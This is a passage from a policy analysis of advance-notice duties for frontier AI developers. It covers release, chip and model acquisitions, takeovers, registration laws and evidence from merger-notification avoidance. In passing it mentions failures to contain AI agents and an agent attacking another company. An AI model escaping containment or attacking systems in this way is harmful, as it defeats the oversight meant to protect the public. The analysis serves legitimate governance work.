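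Either period is long enough to run tests that officials have already prepared and to give defenders a head start, but it is often too short to find a serious flaw, repair it and test the repair. A legislature could let the authority extend the period once, for a fixed time, if it identified a specific and serious problem.

Officials could also get access in stages. They reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, which makes sense for testing safeguards because companies finish those late. But a dangerous ability may already be present when training ends, on day 156 of the example. If officials tested for it then, they would have 44 days before the launch, and could spend the last three weeks testing the finished safeguards.

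### What counts as a release

Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model on 7 April but declined to release it to the public, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Selected partners could already use it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June. A notice duty could have attached when the first partner got access in April, when the public got access in June, or at both points.

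| Form of release | Executive Order 14409 | Secure AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Partner programme or limited preview | Government access comes first | Probably covered as commerce |
| Public launch after a preview | No separate period | Unclear if the model is already in commerce |
| Published weights | Reportedly excluded | Covered, but withdrawal is impossible |
| Update to a released model | Not addressed | Covered only if it counts as a new model |

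The Secure AI Act's headings refer to "public release" while the duty itself refers to commerce, so a developer could argue that a small preview does not count. The law should count it, because otherwise a company could keep adding customers to a "preview" for months without giving notice. The law should exempt access for outsiders who only test the model on the developer's behalf, because delaying them would discourage outside testing.

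A public launch after a preview should still require its own notice, since it greatly changes who can misuse the model. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people when Commerce intervened three days after launch. If the underlying model is the same, the second notice could be brief and focus on the safeguards and the planned scale of access.

Publishing a model's weights calls for the longest notice because nobody can reverse it. The federal framework reportedly does the opposite, giving officials up to a month with closed models, which a company can switch off, and no time with open ones. This may do little harm while the strongest models stay closed, but the authority should not have to rely on developers to keep them that way.

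Updates are harder because they can make a model either safer or more dangerous. GPT-5.6 launched with a setting that lets it reason for longer and a mode that uses several agents on one task. A developer could add features like these to an existing model, making it more capable without changing the weights. But if every update needed 21 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to leave the Amazon bypass open for three weeks before installing the new classifier. The duty should therefore cover updates that substantially increase dangerous capabilities or weaken safeguards, but let developers make urgent repairs immediately and report them afterwards.

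### Harm before release

The main objection to relying on release notices is that they arrive too late to help prevent theft and internal misuse. In the example, notice 30 days before the public launch would arrive on day 170, after staff had been using the model for 80 days, and notice 21 days before would arrive on day 179. By then, a thief could have copied the weights months earlier, and an AI agent could already have attacked another company. After a series of failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

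A strict release duty might even make this problem worse. A company that faced delays at release but no earlier duties would have another reason to keep its best models for its own use.

Release brings risks of its own. The number of users can rise from hundreds to hundreds of millions, and the safeguards meant to control those risks may not exist until shortly before launch. This is a good reason to require notice before release, but it does not justify leaving out the earlier notice of internal use. A developer that had already reported its internal use could send a much shorter notice before release, covering what had changed since then, who would get access and how the final safeguards had performed.

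## Notice when chips, models or companies are acquired

An acquisition always involves a second party with its own records, so an authority can compare the buyer's notice with the seller's. By contrast, a developer can start training a model or using one internally without any outsider knowing. Notice of a chip purchase helps an authority identify who could train a frontier model. When someone buys a finished model, the authority needs to know who now holds the weights and how securely. When someone buys a whole company, the weights may stay on the same servers, but a new owner decides what happens to them.

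### Computing power

Sastry and colleagues make the main case for watching chips. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that officials can count. Few companies can supply them. When the paper appeared in 2024, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and only ASML built the machines TSMC needed. Someone could hide a frontier cluster underground, but it would cost much more. A developer has to buy or rent chips before it can train anything, so notice given when it acquires them can come earlier than notice at any other stage.

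Executive Order 14110 covered hardware as well as training. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Until Commerce set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. Because the duty covered possession, it applied to existing clusters as well as new ones.

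Because the reporting duty covered only clusters in a single data centre, a company could avoid it by dividing its machines between two neighbouring buildings. Commerce dropped that condition in the rule it proposed in the Federal Register in 2024, and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. Companies would have reported clusters on the same quarterly schedule as training runs, but the rule never took effect.

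The threshold of 10^20 operations a second was high. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example can together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the threshold, yet they can train a model past 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. To cover everyone who can train such a model, a cluster definition has to include clusters that would take several months to do it.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed duties at three points, in a plan reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware for AI would vet their customers and report large purchases or heavy use. Developers would notify an oversight body before training and obtain a licence before release. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Reed's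 office, stressed that the plan applied only to models that nobody had yet developed. It makes sense to place the hardware duty on suppliers because they are few and have less reason than a developer to conceal the developer's project.

Senator Warner's data-centre bill has the clearest lead time. Under the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), the operator of a new data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts would have to file at least 180 days before the centre began operating. The filing would include estimates of water, electricity and backup power for the first year, along with rules on the site's distance from neighbouring property. An operator that knowingly failed to file could pay up to $100,000 a day. The information is useful to neighbours and utilities, but none of it concerns chips or models, and King & Spalding note that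 the duty would apply whether or not the site did any AI work.

Electricity use is still a useful clue. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the example company's cluster would need 30 megawatts. Warner's bill would therefore cover it, even though the order's definition did not. An authority could also compare a site's electricity use with the computing power its owner reported.

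The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), a bill about data centres' power sources, includes in its definition of a covered company any private company that plans to run a data centre of at least 20 megawatts within five years. Five-year building plans may be useful to power grid planners, but they are almost no help in predicting a particular model.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose the example company's data centre opens on day 0, when pretraining starts. Under Warner's bill, its estimates would be due by day −180, which is 120 days before the company approves its plan for the model and 380 days before the model's release. An authority could use the time to hire staff or help secure the site, but could not ask about a model the company had not yet planned. A year later, the company might train a more dangerous successor on the same chips, with no new purchase to alert anyone.

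The buyer of the chips may not be the developer either. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that most AI development took place on rented chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. If Microsoft gave notice of a new data centre, officials would not learn which customer was going to train a model there.

Executive Order 14110 addressed part of this problem by directing Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Those reports would not have covered American customers, though they had to report their own training. The senators' framework would have covered large rentals by anyone. That is the better approach, because a customer who reserves thousands of chips for three months is probably about to train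 a model, while a new building could be for almost any kind of computing.

Even when the authority knows who controls a cluster, it may not know whether the cluster is training a model or serving customers. Sastry and colleagues note that serving customers requires constant internet traffic, whereas training usually draws on data stored nearby, so network records could help tell the two apart. But a company that uses thousands of AI agents for its own research may also produce little outside traffic, so internal deployment could look much like training.

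Buyers can also split purchases among affiliates or make them abroad. Commerce's proposed rule covered the foreign branches of American companies but did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so a developer might have escaped the duty by having such a subsidiary own the cluster. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of an advanced chip. Auditors could then follow chips through subsidiaries and across borders. Companies in many countries would have to cooperate, and the paper leaves open how to put a unique identifier on each chip cheaply without damaging it.

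Two other bills in the U.S. Congress concern chip exports. According to ExecutiveGov, the GAIN AI Act would require a company seeking an export licence for advanced chips to offer them to American buyers first, with a public notice period of at least 15 business days. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* would require a licence to export or transfer certain chips. If sellers can file before individual exports, they could probably also file before very large domestic sales.

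Warner's bill would make the energy and environment departments publish operators' filings every year, overriding any confidentiality agreements that would prevent it. Rivals could use the electricity figures to estimate a company's computing power. Even so, neighbours may have a good claim to those figures, but an authority that only wants to know who can train frontier models could keep chip counts confidential.

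Notice of a hardware purchase is most useful as a check on other notices. If a company has bought 100,000 advanced chips but reported no plans to train a model, officials know to question it. Purchase notice is a poor replacement for notice of training or internal use, because buying chips does not commit a company to any particular model. A company can also take some of the riskiest steps, such as letting a model change its own training code, without buying more chips.

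### When a model changes hands

The model in the example has 2 × 10^11 parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A seller can hand over a copy and keep its own, so lawmakers have to decide whether to require notice when ownership changes or when someone new holds the weights.

The New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement when ownership of the model changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, includes a similar rule in its registration scheme. An earlier bill, described in AGORA's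 *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), tied its duty to custody rather than ownership, but it lapsed.

| Law or bill | Event that requires a filing | When the filing is due | Penalty per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | A frontier model gets a new owner, or reported facts materially change | "Whenever" this happens, with no lead time | $1,000 |
| FRONTIER Act | The same | No later than the day it happens | $10,000 |
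| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | A developer sells a model or otherwise gives access to it outside its custody | Before the sale or release, with up to 90 days for a review | Up to $1 million |

The ownership rules give officials almost no warning. A developer could comply with the FRONTIER Act by filing on the day of the sale, and New York's wording might allow it to file afterwards. These filings would keep a list of owners up to date, but an authority that wants to ask about the buyer's security would need notice before the sale. Thirty days' notice would rarely delay a sale, because the parties normally need time to negotiate and prepare the transfer.

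A transfer rule based on ownership also misses much of the risk. A developer could license complete copies of its weights to ten companies and remain the only owner, so the rule would not apply, even though thieves would have ten more places to steal the weights from. The 2024 bill's custody test would have covered those licences. But the test applied only to developers' own actions, so a buyer that resold the weights without further training would apparently have owed no notice.

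The seller should file the notice, since it controls when the copy leaves and knows the model's test results. Only the buyer knows how it will use and protect the weights, so the buyer should have to supply that information. The buyer also needs to take on the developer's duties after the sale, but current definitions do not guarantee this. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so a company that only bought one may not qualify. New York defines the term similarly, although its penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a model without a current disclosure.

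Notice of every acquisition is impossible when weights are published openly. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy takes relatively little computing power to run, which makes it extremely hard to find. The publisher therefore has to give notice before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing weights can count as a substantial modification of the model, which requires a public report. But the developer could issue the report at the same moment as the weights, which is too late. After publication, an authority could still use reports from cloud companies to look for the few users who matter most, such as a company that rents thousands of chips to train the model further.

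Someone who steals model weights will not give notice, but the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

### When the company changes hands

A change of control can make a model more dangerous without anyone moving the weights. A new owner can cut the security budget, replace the people who approve releases, or decide to publish the weights.

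The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act cover some of these deals indirectly. A privately held developer's disclosure statement must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, so a new owner of that size should count as a material change. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50 per cent. An investor could buy 40 per cent of its shares, which is often enough to control a company in practice, without being listed.

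Size thresholds can delay the filing further. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure duty applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and exceed a revenue threshold. If a large technology company bought a smaller developer, the purchase could bring that developer under the duty for the first time. The developer would have at least 90 days to file, so the authority might not learn about the new owner until three months after the purchase.

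Foreign-investment review already covers part of this problem. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can examine deals that give a foreign buyer control of an American company, and some smaller foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology. Most filings are voluntary, but the parties to certain deals must file at least 30 days before closing. The four senators suggested the committee as one possible model for their AI oversight body. However, the committee has no role when one American company buys another, even if the buyer's security is much worse than the seller's.

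A notice duty for AI companies should therefore apply to buyers of any nationality and depend on whether the buyer gains control, not on a fixed share of ownership. It would still miss a buyer that hired a developer's staff and licensed its technology instead of buying the company, a practice merger authorities already know. The notice should cover whether the buyer will keep the developer's security measures, safety framework and limits on internal use. News of a possible takeover can move share prices, so the companies could give notice confidentially and only after signing an agreement. In large deals, that would normally leave the authority several weeks before the new owner took control.

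## Registration and regular reports instead of a single trigger

A duty that attaches to one event does not cover what the developer does before or after it. To close this gap, a legislature can either register the developer and require regular reports on all its frontier work, or follow each model from plan to release and require more detail at every stage.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI companies instead of particular models. They object to compute thresholds partly because nobody can define training compute neatly. For example, it is unclear whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or whether a small model counts too if a company trains it with a more efficient design it discovered using a covered model. A legislature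 could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to exploit the answers.

Some risks also do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such theft. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent with no knowledge of bioweapons and the other is a weaker model with that knowledge.

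Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing, because a developer keeps changing its models and the systems around them. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does.

The proposal's sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods, and the list of big spenders changes slowly. Covered companies would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and how they had looked for them. Between reports, they would disclose major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial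 risk of severe harm, whether they called the step a new model, an update or a new way of training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore do not rely on regular reports alone. They leave open whether a company would have to disclose a major decision before carrying it out. Such a requirement would be an advance notice duty, and it would not require anyone to define what counts as a new model. The developer would still have to judge which decisions were major, so the law would need to list some.

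They concede that their approach could miss dangerous models built by smaller companies, and that they do not have a very good answer if such models become common. They maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed U.S. federal bill of this kind is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has three tiers of developers. A developer is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

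| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published report on a model | All frontier developers | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Renewed yearly, or earlier if a model changes owner or the reported facts materially change |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | At least every three months, unless the Commerce Department agrees to another schedule |
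| Assessment by a licensed outside organisation | Very large developers | At least every six months |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. Unlike a licence, this only requires the developer to file the statement and pay a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contact people, so officials can find out whom to call. It does not have to mention any model, so it does not help them work out what to ask about.

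In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsors say that tying coverage to research and development spending spares smaller innovators from federal red tape. But spending matters only once a company has passed the compute threshold, so a company could spend $20 billion on models that each used 9 × 10^25 operations and have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this kind of hybrid, in which a model-based test triggers company-wide duties. They consider it a sensible intermediate step but warn that it keeps some of the faults of a model-based trigger.

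The revenue test leaves another gap. A laboratory that sells nothing could spend $5 billion and train a model past 10^26 operations without counting as a large developer. It would have to report serious incidents but would not have to submit summaries of internal use, even though all its use would be internal. A test based on spending alone would cover it.

Commerce could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The bill requires officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting them. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it. The ban on lowering it protects small companies from an agency that keeps expanding its reach, but the revenue and spending tests already protect them from the heavier duties.

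The bill's emergency powers cover more than its reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding each time. Violations could cost $10 million a day. But developers would not have to tell Commerce before starting a training run or using a model internally, so Commerce might not learn of these activities in time to stop them.

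Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would partly address the worry that notice turns into informal licensing, as critics said it did with Fable 5. Officials could still impose export controls if they gave a different reason.

The U.S. House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, when it had six sponsors, three from each party. Its record showed no further action by September. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any AI bill will then face a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

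### New York and Illinois

New York has already enacted a similar registration scheme. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) covers developers that have passed 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They renew their disclosure statements every two years instead of every year. As under the federal bill, they publish a report before or at deployment and submit summaries of internal risk every three months, or on another schedule that officials accept. California's SB 53 does not require officials to approve a different schedule.

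New York's law does not provide for emergency orders, but it lets the new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require notice before internal deployment without waiting for a new statute. A developer might object that the law's own examples, such as providing information after an incident and sharing safety frameworks, are more modest than advance notice.

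Illinois followed in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions as nearly identical. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which KPMG describes as a check on compliance. Such an audit can discourage false reports, but it comes up to a year after the events it examines.

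Companies may end up treating the three laws as one. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states also pool what they learn by exchanging confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

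The FRONTIER Act could end this arrangement, because it would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers on transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "new", so a court might have to decide whether the existing state laws survive. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports instead.

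### Notice in stages

The alternative to regular reports is to oversee each model from training to deployment. *Certified Safe* proposes an approval process of this kind, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need the regulator's authorisation to start training a model above a large compute threshold. During training, the developer and regulator would draw up the requirements for deployment and plan experiments to show that the model meets them. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for use.

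A rule could require only notice at the same stages. The dates below refer to the earlier example, in which pretraining starts on day 0 and the company releases the model on day 200.

| Stage | Under approval | Under notice alone | Due in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The regulator authorises the run | The developer files the model's details, a timetable, a capability forecast and its security measures | Before day 0 |
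| During training | Both sides settle the requirements and experiments | The developer files its test plan and compares early measurements with the forecast | By day 69, when pretraining ends |
| Before deployment | The regulator checks the results and sets conditions | The developer files the results, safeguards and intended uses | Before day 200 |
| After deployment | The developer keeps up the required safeguards | The developer reports substantial changes and incidents | After day 200 |

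The scheme avoids much of the hardest work by not requiring approvals. *Certified Safe* identifies five major challenges, including writing a complete list of requirements for a safe model and designing reliable experiments to test each one. A regulator cannot sensibly approve models until it has done both, but it can receive notices now, and the information in them might help it learn what the requirements should be.

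Each notice would only have to update the one before it, and officials could spend their time on models that turned out differently than forecast.

The stages need one change: a separate notice should be due before the first internal deployment, whether or not training has finished. *Certified Safe* assumes that training comes first and deployment later, and it lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, as another major challenge. In the example, a notice due at the end of training would arrive 66 days after internal use began.

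Staged notice also brings back the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid, because officials have to know which model each notice is about. A company that merges two models and adds new tools could call the result an update and skip the early stages. With five notices per model, a company that built ten models a year would file 50 notices, and far more if every fine-tuned variant counted as a model.

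### A model that comes and goes between reports

Suppose again that a company's summaries of internal risk are due on the last day of each quarter. The company has 60,000 chips, three times as many as in the earlier example, and runs them at the same efficiency. In 52 days it can train a model with about 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

| Date | What the company does | What regular reports tell the authority |
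|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Sends its first-quarter summary | Nothing about the new model |
| 3 April | Starts training | Nothing |
| 25 May | Finishes training | Nothing |
| 1 June | Lets the model write training code for its successor | Nothing |
| 24 June | Replaces the model with the successor | Nothing |
| 30 June | Sends its second-quarter summary | The first account of risks from the model's use |

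The authority first hears of the model 88 days after training began and six days after the company stopped using it. By then the successor is running on code that the earlier model wrote. The company has complied with the reporting duty throughout, and never owed a deployment report because no outsider used the model. Under staged notice, the authority would have received notices before 3 April, by 25 May and before 1 June. The last two could have been only a week apart, so even staged notice can leave the authority little time when a developer moves fast.

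Shorter intervals would help, but monthly summaries would still come too late for anything the company started and finished within a month. It would be better for the regular reports to cover planned work. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal asked about training planned for the next six months, and a report on 31 March could have listed both the April run and the intended use of the model in June. The company would then have to send a separate notice only for plans the report had not mentioned.

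### Does continuing access make notice unnecessary?

Defenders of the developer-based approach can reply that an outside assessor with continuing access would see the April run even if the company filed no notice. The FRONTIER Act would entitle assessors to access unredacted records, staff and systems, and their work would cover internal use as well as release. An assessor could also discover uses the company failed to report and unknown flaws like those METR's reviewer found at Anthropic.

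But the developer must provide access "upon request", so the assessor has to know what to ask for. Only very large developers would need an assessor. If Commerce took the full 180 days the bill allows for writing the licensing rules, and licensed the first assessor immediately afterwards, existing companies would have another year to hire one.

The assessor also works on a different timetable from the authority. Besides its six-monthly report, it must write to Commerce within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Suppose it notices the model's new role on 1 June and reaches that decision on 5 June. Its report is due by 12 June, and the developer's formal response could reach Commerce as late as 3 July, nine days after the company replaced the model. The assessor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary sooner, within 72 hours.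 A planned step that had not yet worried anyone would not require a special report.

Continuing access is therefore a good reason to keep notices short, but not to abolish them. A developer that already gives an assessor access to its systems could send the assessor and the authority a brief message naming the model, the planned step and the date. The assessor could check the message against the developer's records and would know what to examine first.

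## Can developers avoid the trigger? Evidence from merger notification

A developer that would rather not give notice can look for a way to do the same work without meeting the trigger. Companies planning mergers in the United States have faced a similar choice since Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976, and economists have measured how they responded.

Before the Act, companies could complete a merger without the government knowing. They had good reason to hurry, because merged businesses are hard to separate. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, recalls the case of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in a market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

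### How the Act works

The parties to a large deal must notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait before closing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) estimates that about 15 to 20 per cent of American deals require this notice.

Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates* (2026) gives the current minimum deal value as $133.9 million, for deals that close on or after 17 February 2026. Between that figure and $535.5 million, the parties generally have to file only if one of them has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets (Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds*, 2026) and the other has about a tenth as much. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties does not matter.

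A startup with little revenue and few recorded assets can therefore sell for $500 million without a filing. Chicago Booth describes research by Kepler, McClure and Stewart, who found that hundreds of sizable acquisitions a year go unreported because the test counts only assets on the balance sheet. These companies don't have to manipulate anything to avoid filing, because the test already leaves out data, unfinished research and other intangible assets that a company creates for itself. It could easily leave out a model's weights too.

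Merging parties can file with a signed letter of intent instead of a final contract if they swear that they intend in good faith to complete the deal. They then have a year after the waiting period to close it. An AI law could treat planned training the same way. A developer could file once a senior officer had approved the budget and sworn that the company meant to go ahead, and the notice would lapse if the run did not start within a year.

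The waiting period is usually 30 days. If officials want more information, they issue a "second request", which extends the wait, usually until 30 days after the parties have substantially complied. Officials generally cannot disclose the filings. The penalty for closing early is up to $53,088 a day, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update* (2026). At that rate, a full year in breach would cost about $19 million, a minor expense in a deal worth billions.

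In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer form, which asked about matters such as supply relationships and products still in development. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. The Congressional Research Service reports that the court put the extra cost at about $139 million a year and found that the FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. The court also noted that 92 per cent of reported deals prompt no investigation or further questions. The FTC's appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026 (Epstein Becker Green's *HSR Form Dispute*, 2026), and the agencies hope to propose a new rule by then (Mondaq's *HSR Update*, 2026). Companies can use the old form in the meantime. An AI authority that demanded a long notice from every developer could face a similar legal challenge, so it would be safer to ask for a short one and send questions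 to the few developers whose notices look unusual.

### What happened when Congress exempted more deals

In 2001 the minimum deal size for merger notification rose from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses this change as a natural experiment, comparing newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, it also compares mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm customers, with all other mergers, because a boom or recession should have affected both kinds alike.

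Notifications fell by 70 per cent, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Among those deals, mergers between competitors rose sharply compared with other mergers. There was no similar rise among the deals that companies still had to report. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers between competitors a year.

The fall in investigations is the finding most relevant to AI. The agencies kept the power to challenge small mergers, but they largely stopped investigating them once companies no longer had to report them. Similarly, an AI authority with strong powers over unreported models could easily end up rarely investigating them.

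The study shows that companies responded to the exemption, but it does not show that any particular company arranged a deal to avoid review. As Stapp points out, some may have bought more small rivals simply because the exemption spared them legal costs and uncertainty. He adds that the industry categories in the data are much broader than the markets in which companies compete, so many of the companies counted as competitors may not have been rivals. Wollmann does not claim to have measured the harm, though his later work on kidney dialysis comes closer. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

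Companies also became more secretive about exempt deals. About 60 per cent of American mergers have no published price. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that after 2001 the number of these mergers grew by nearly 50 per cent relative to those with a published price. Lawyers had been warning clients that an announcement could alert the authorities to a merger they might otherwise miss. A developer whose models stay just below a compute threshold would have a similar reason to stop publishing training figures.

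### Deals just below the threshold

An unusual number of deals just below a threshold is better evidence of intent, but people's preference for round numbers can also produce such a cluster. In Wollmann's data, 293 deals had a price of exactly $50 million, while nearby $100,000-wide price bands each contained ten or fewer. He therefore did not look for a cluster around the new threshold. But since 2005 the FTC has adjusted the threshold every year in line with national income, so it is now rarely a round number, which makes clusters easier to interpret.

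Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, studied American deals in all industries from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the notification thresholds. They described their checks in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post (2021). The cluster moved each year with the threshold. It did not appear at the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt.

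Buyers paid less up front, but more often promised later payments that depended on results and more often kept the seller's chief executive on, which suggests how the parties kept the price down. When the companies were direct competitors, their rivals' share prices tended to rise, which is consistent with investors thinking competition had weakened. In the retail industry, product prices also rose.

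An excess of deals just below the threshold is strong evidence that some companies aim to stay under it, but it doesn't show which ones. If researchers expected 100 deals in a price band and found 140, the parties to about 40 of them probably adjusted their price, and the other 100 deals would have been there anyway.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tracked whether buyers continued or abandoned more than 16,000 drug projects. They also compared deals up to 5 per cent below the merger notification threshold with deals up to 5 per cent above it. Deals clustered below the threshold only when the buyer already had a drug or project that would compete with the seller's.

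| | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the buyer discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| Projects that reached the market | 1.8% | 9.1% |

The researchers repeated the comparison at an invented threshold with no legal effect and found no significant difference, so the slightly lower deal prices do not explain the result. The groups may be small, because the percentages below the threshold would fit a set of only 56 projects, one of which reached the market. An abandoned drug is also not direct evidence of the buyer's intent. Still, the pattern suggests that buyers with the most to fear from review were the most likely to stay below the threshold. *Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that prices of drugs for similar conditions rose by more than 88 per cent after deals not reported to regulators.

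In 2021, the FTC examined 616 unreported acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold, though other exemptions may have applied. Another nine would have exceeded it if the companies had counted deferred or conditional pay for founders and key staff, and three more if they had counted debts they took over. These 12 deals show that whether a deal exceeds the threshold can depend on what counts towards its price. But nearly two-thirds of the 616 were worth $25 million or less, so most probably went unreported just because they were small. The count also left out "hiring events", which have since become much more important in AI.

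### Licences and hiring instead of mergers

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the AI startup Inflection, along with most of its staff. It also reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a nonexclusive licence to its models. Microsoft got much of what a buyer of the company would want, but Inflection stayed in business as a separate firm.

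Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the staff, know-how and licence Microsoft obtained from Inflection together amounted to enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered the deal a merger, but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany. In the United States, the FTC reportedly investigated whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid notification.

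In December 2025, Nvidia paid the chip designer Groq $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence and hired Groq's chief executive, president and core engineers. The companies apparently did not file under the Act. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the FTC has long held that a nonexclusive licence is not an asset under the Act, and hiring people does not require a filing either.

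Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that Nvidia had evaded the law. They argued that other companies would get less from Groq's technology now that its key engineers had left. The law firm HSF Kramer replies that the deal had real economic substance, since Groq still operates and can license the same technology to anyone. The firm is probably right about the current rule. The senators' argument supports changing the definition of an acquisition better than it shows that Nvidia evaded the existing one. In the same month, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether the notification form and regulations should cover such deals.

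An AI law could avoid this dispute by defining a transfer according to what the recipient gains. It could require notice when a company obtains a copy of a frontier model's weights, whoever owns them, or when it licenses a developer's technology and, within six months, hires more than half of the staff who built it.

### Ways around each AI trigger

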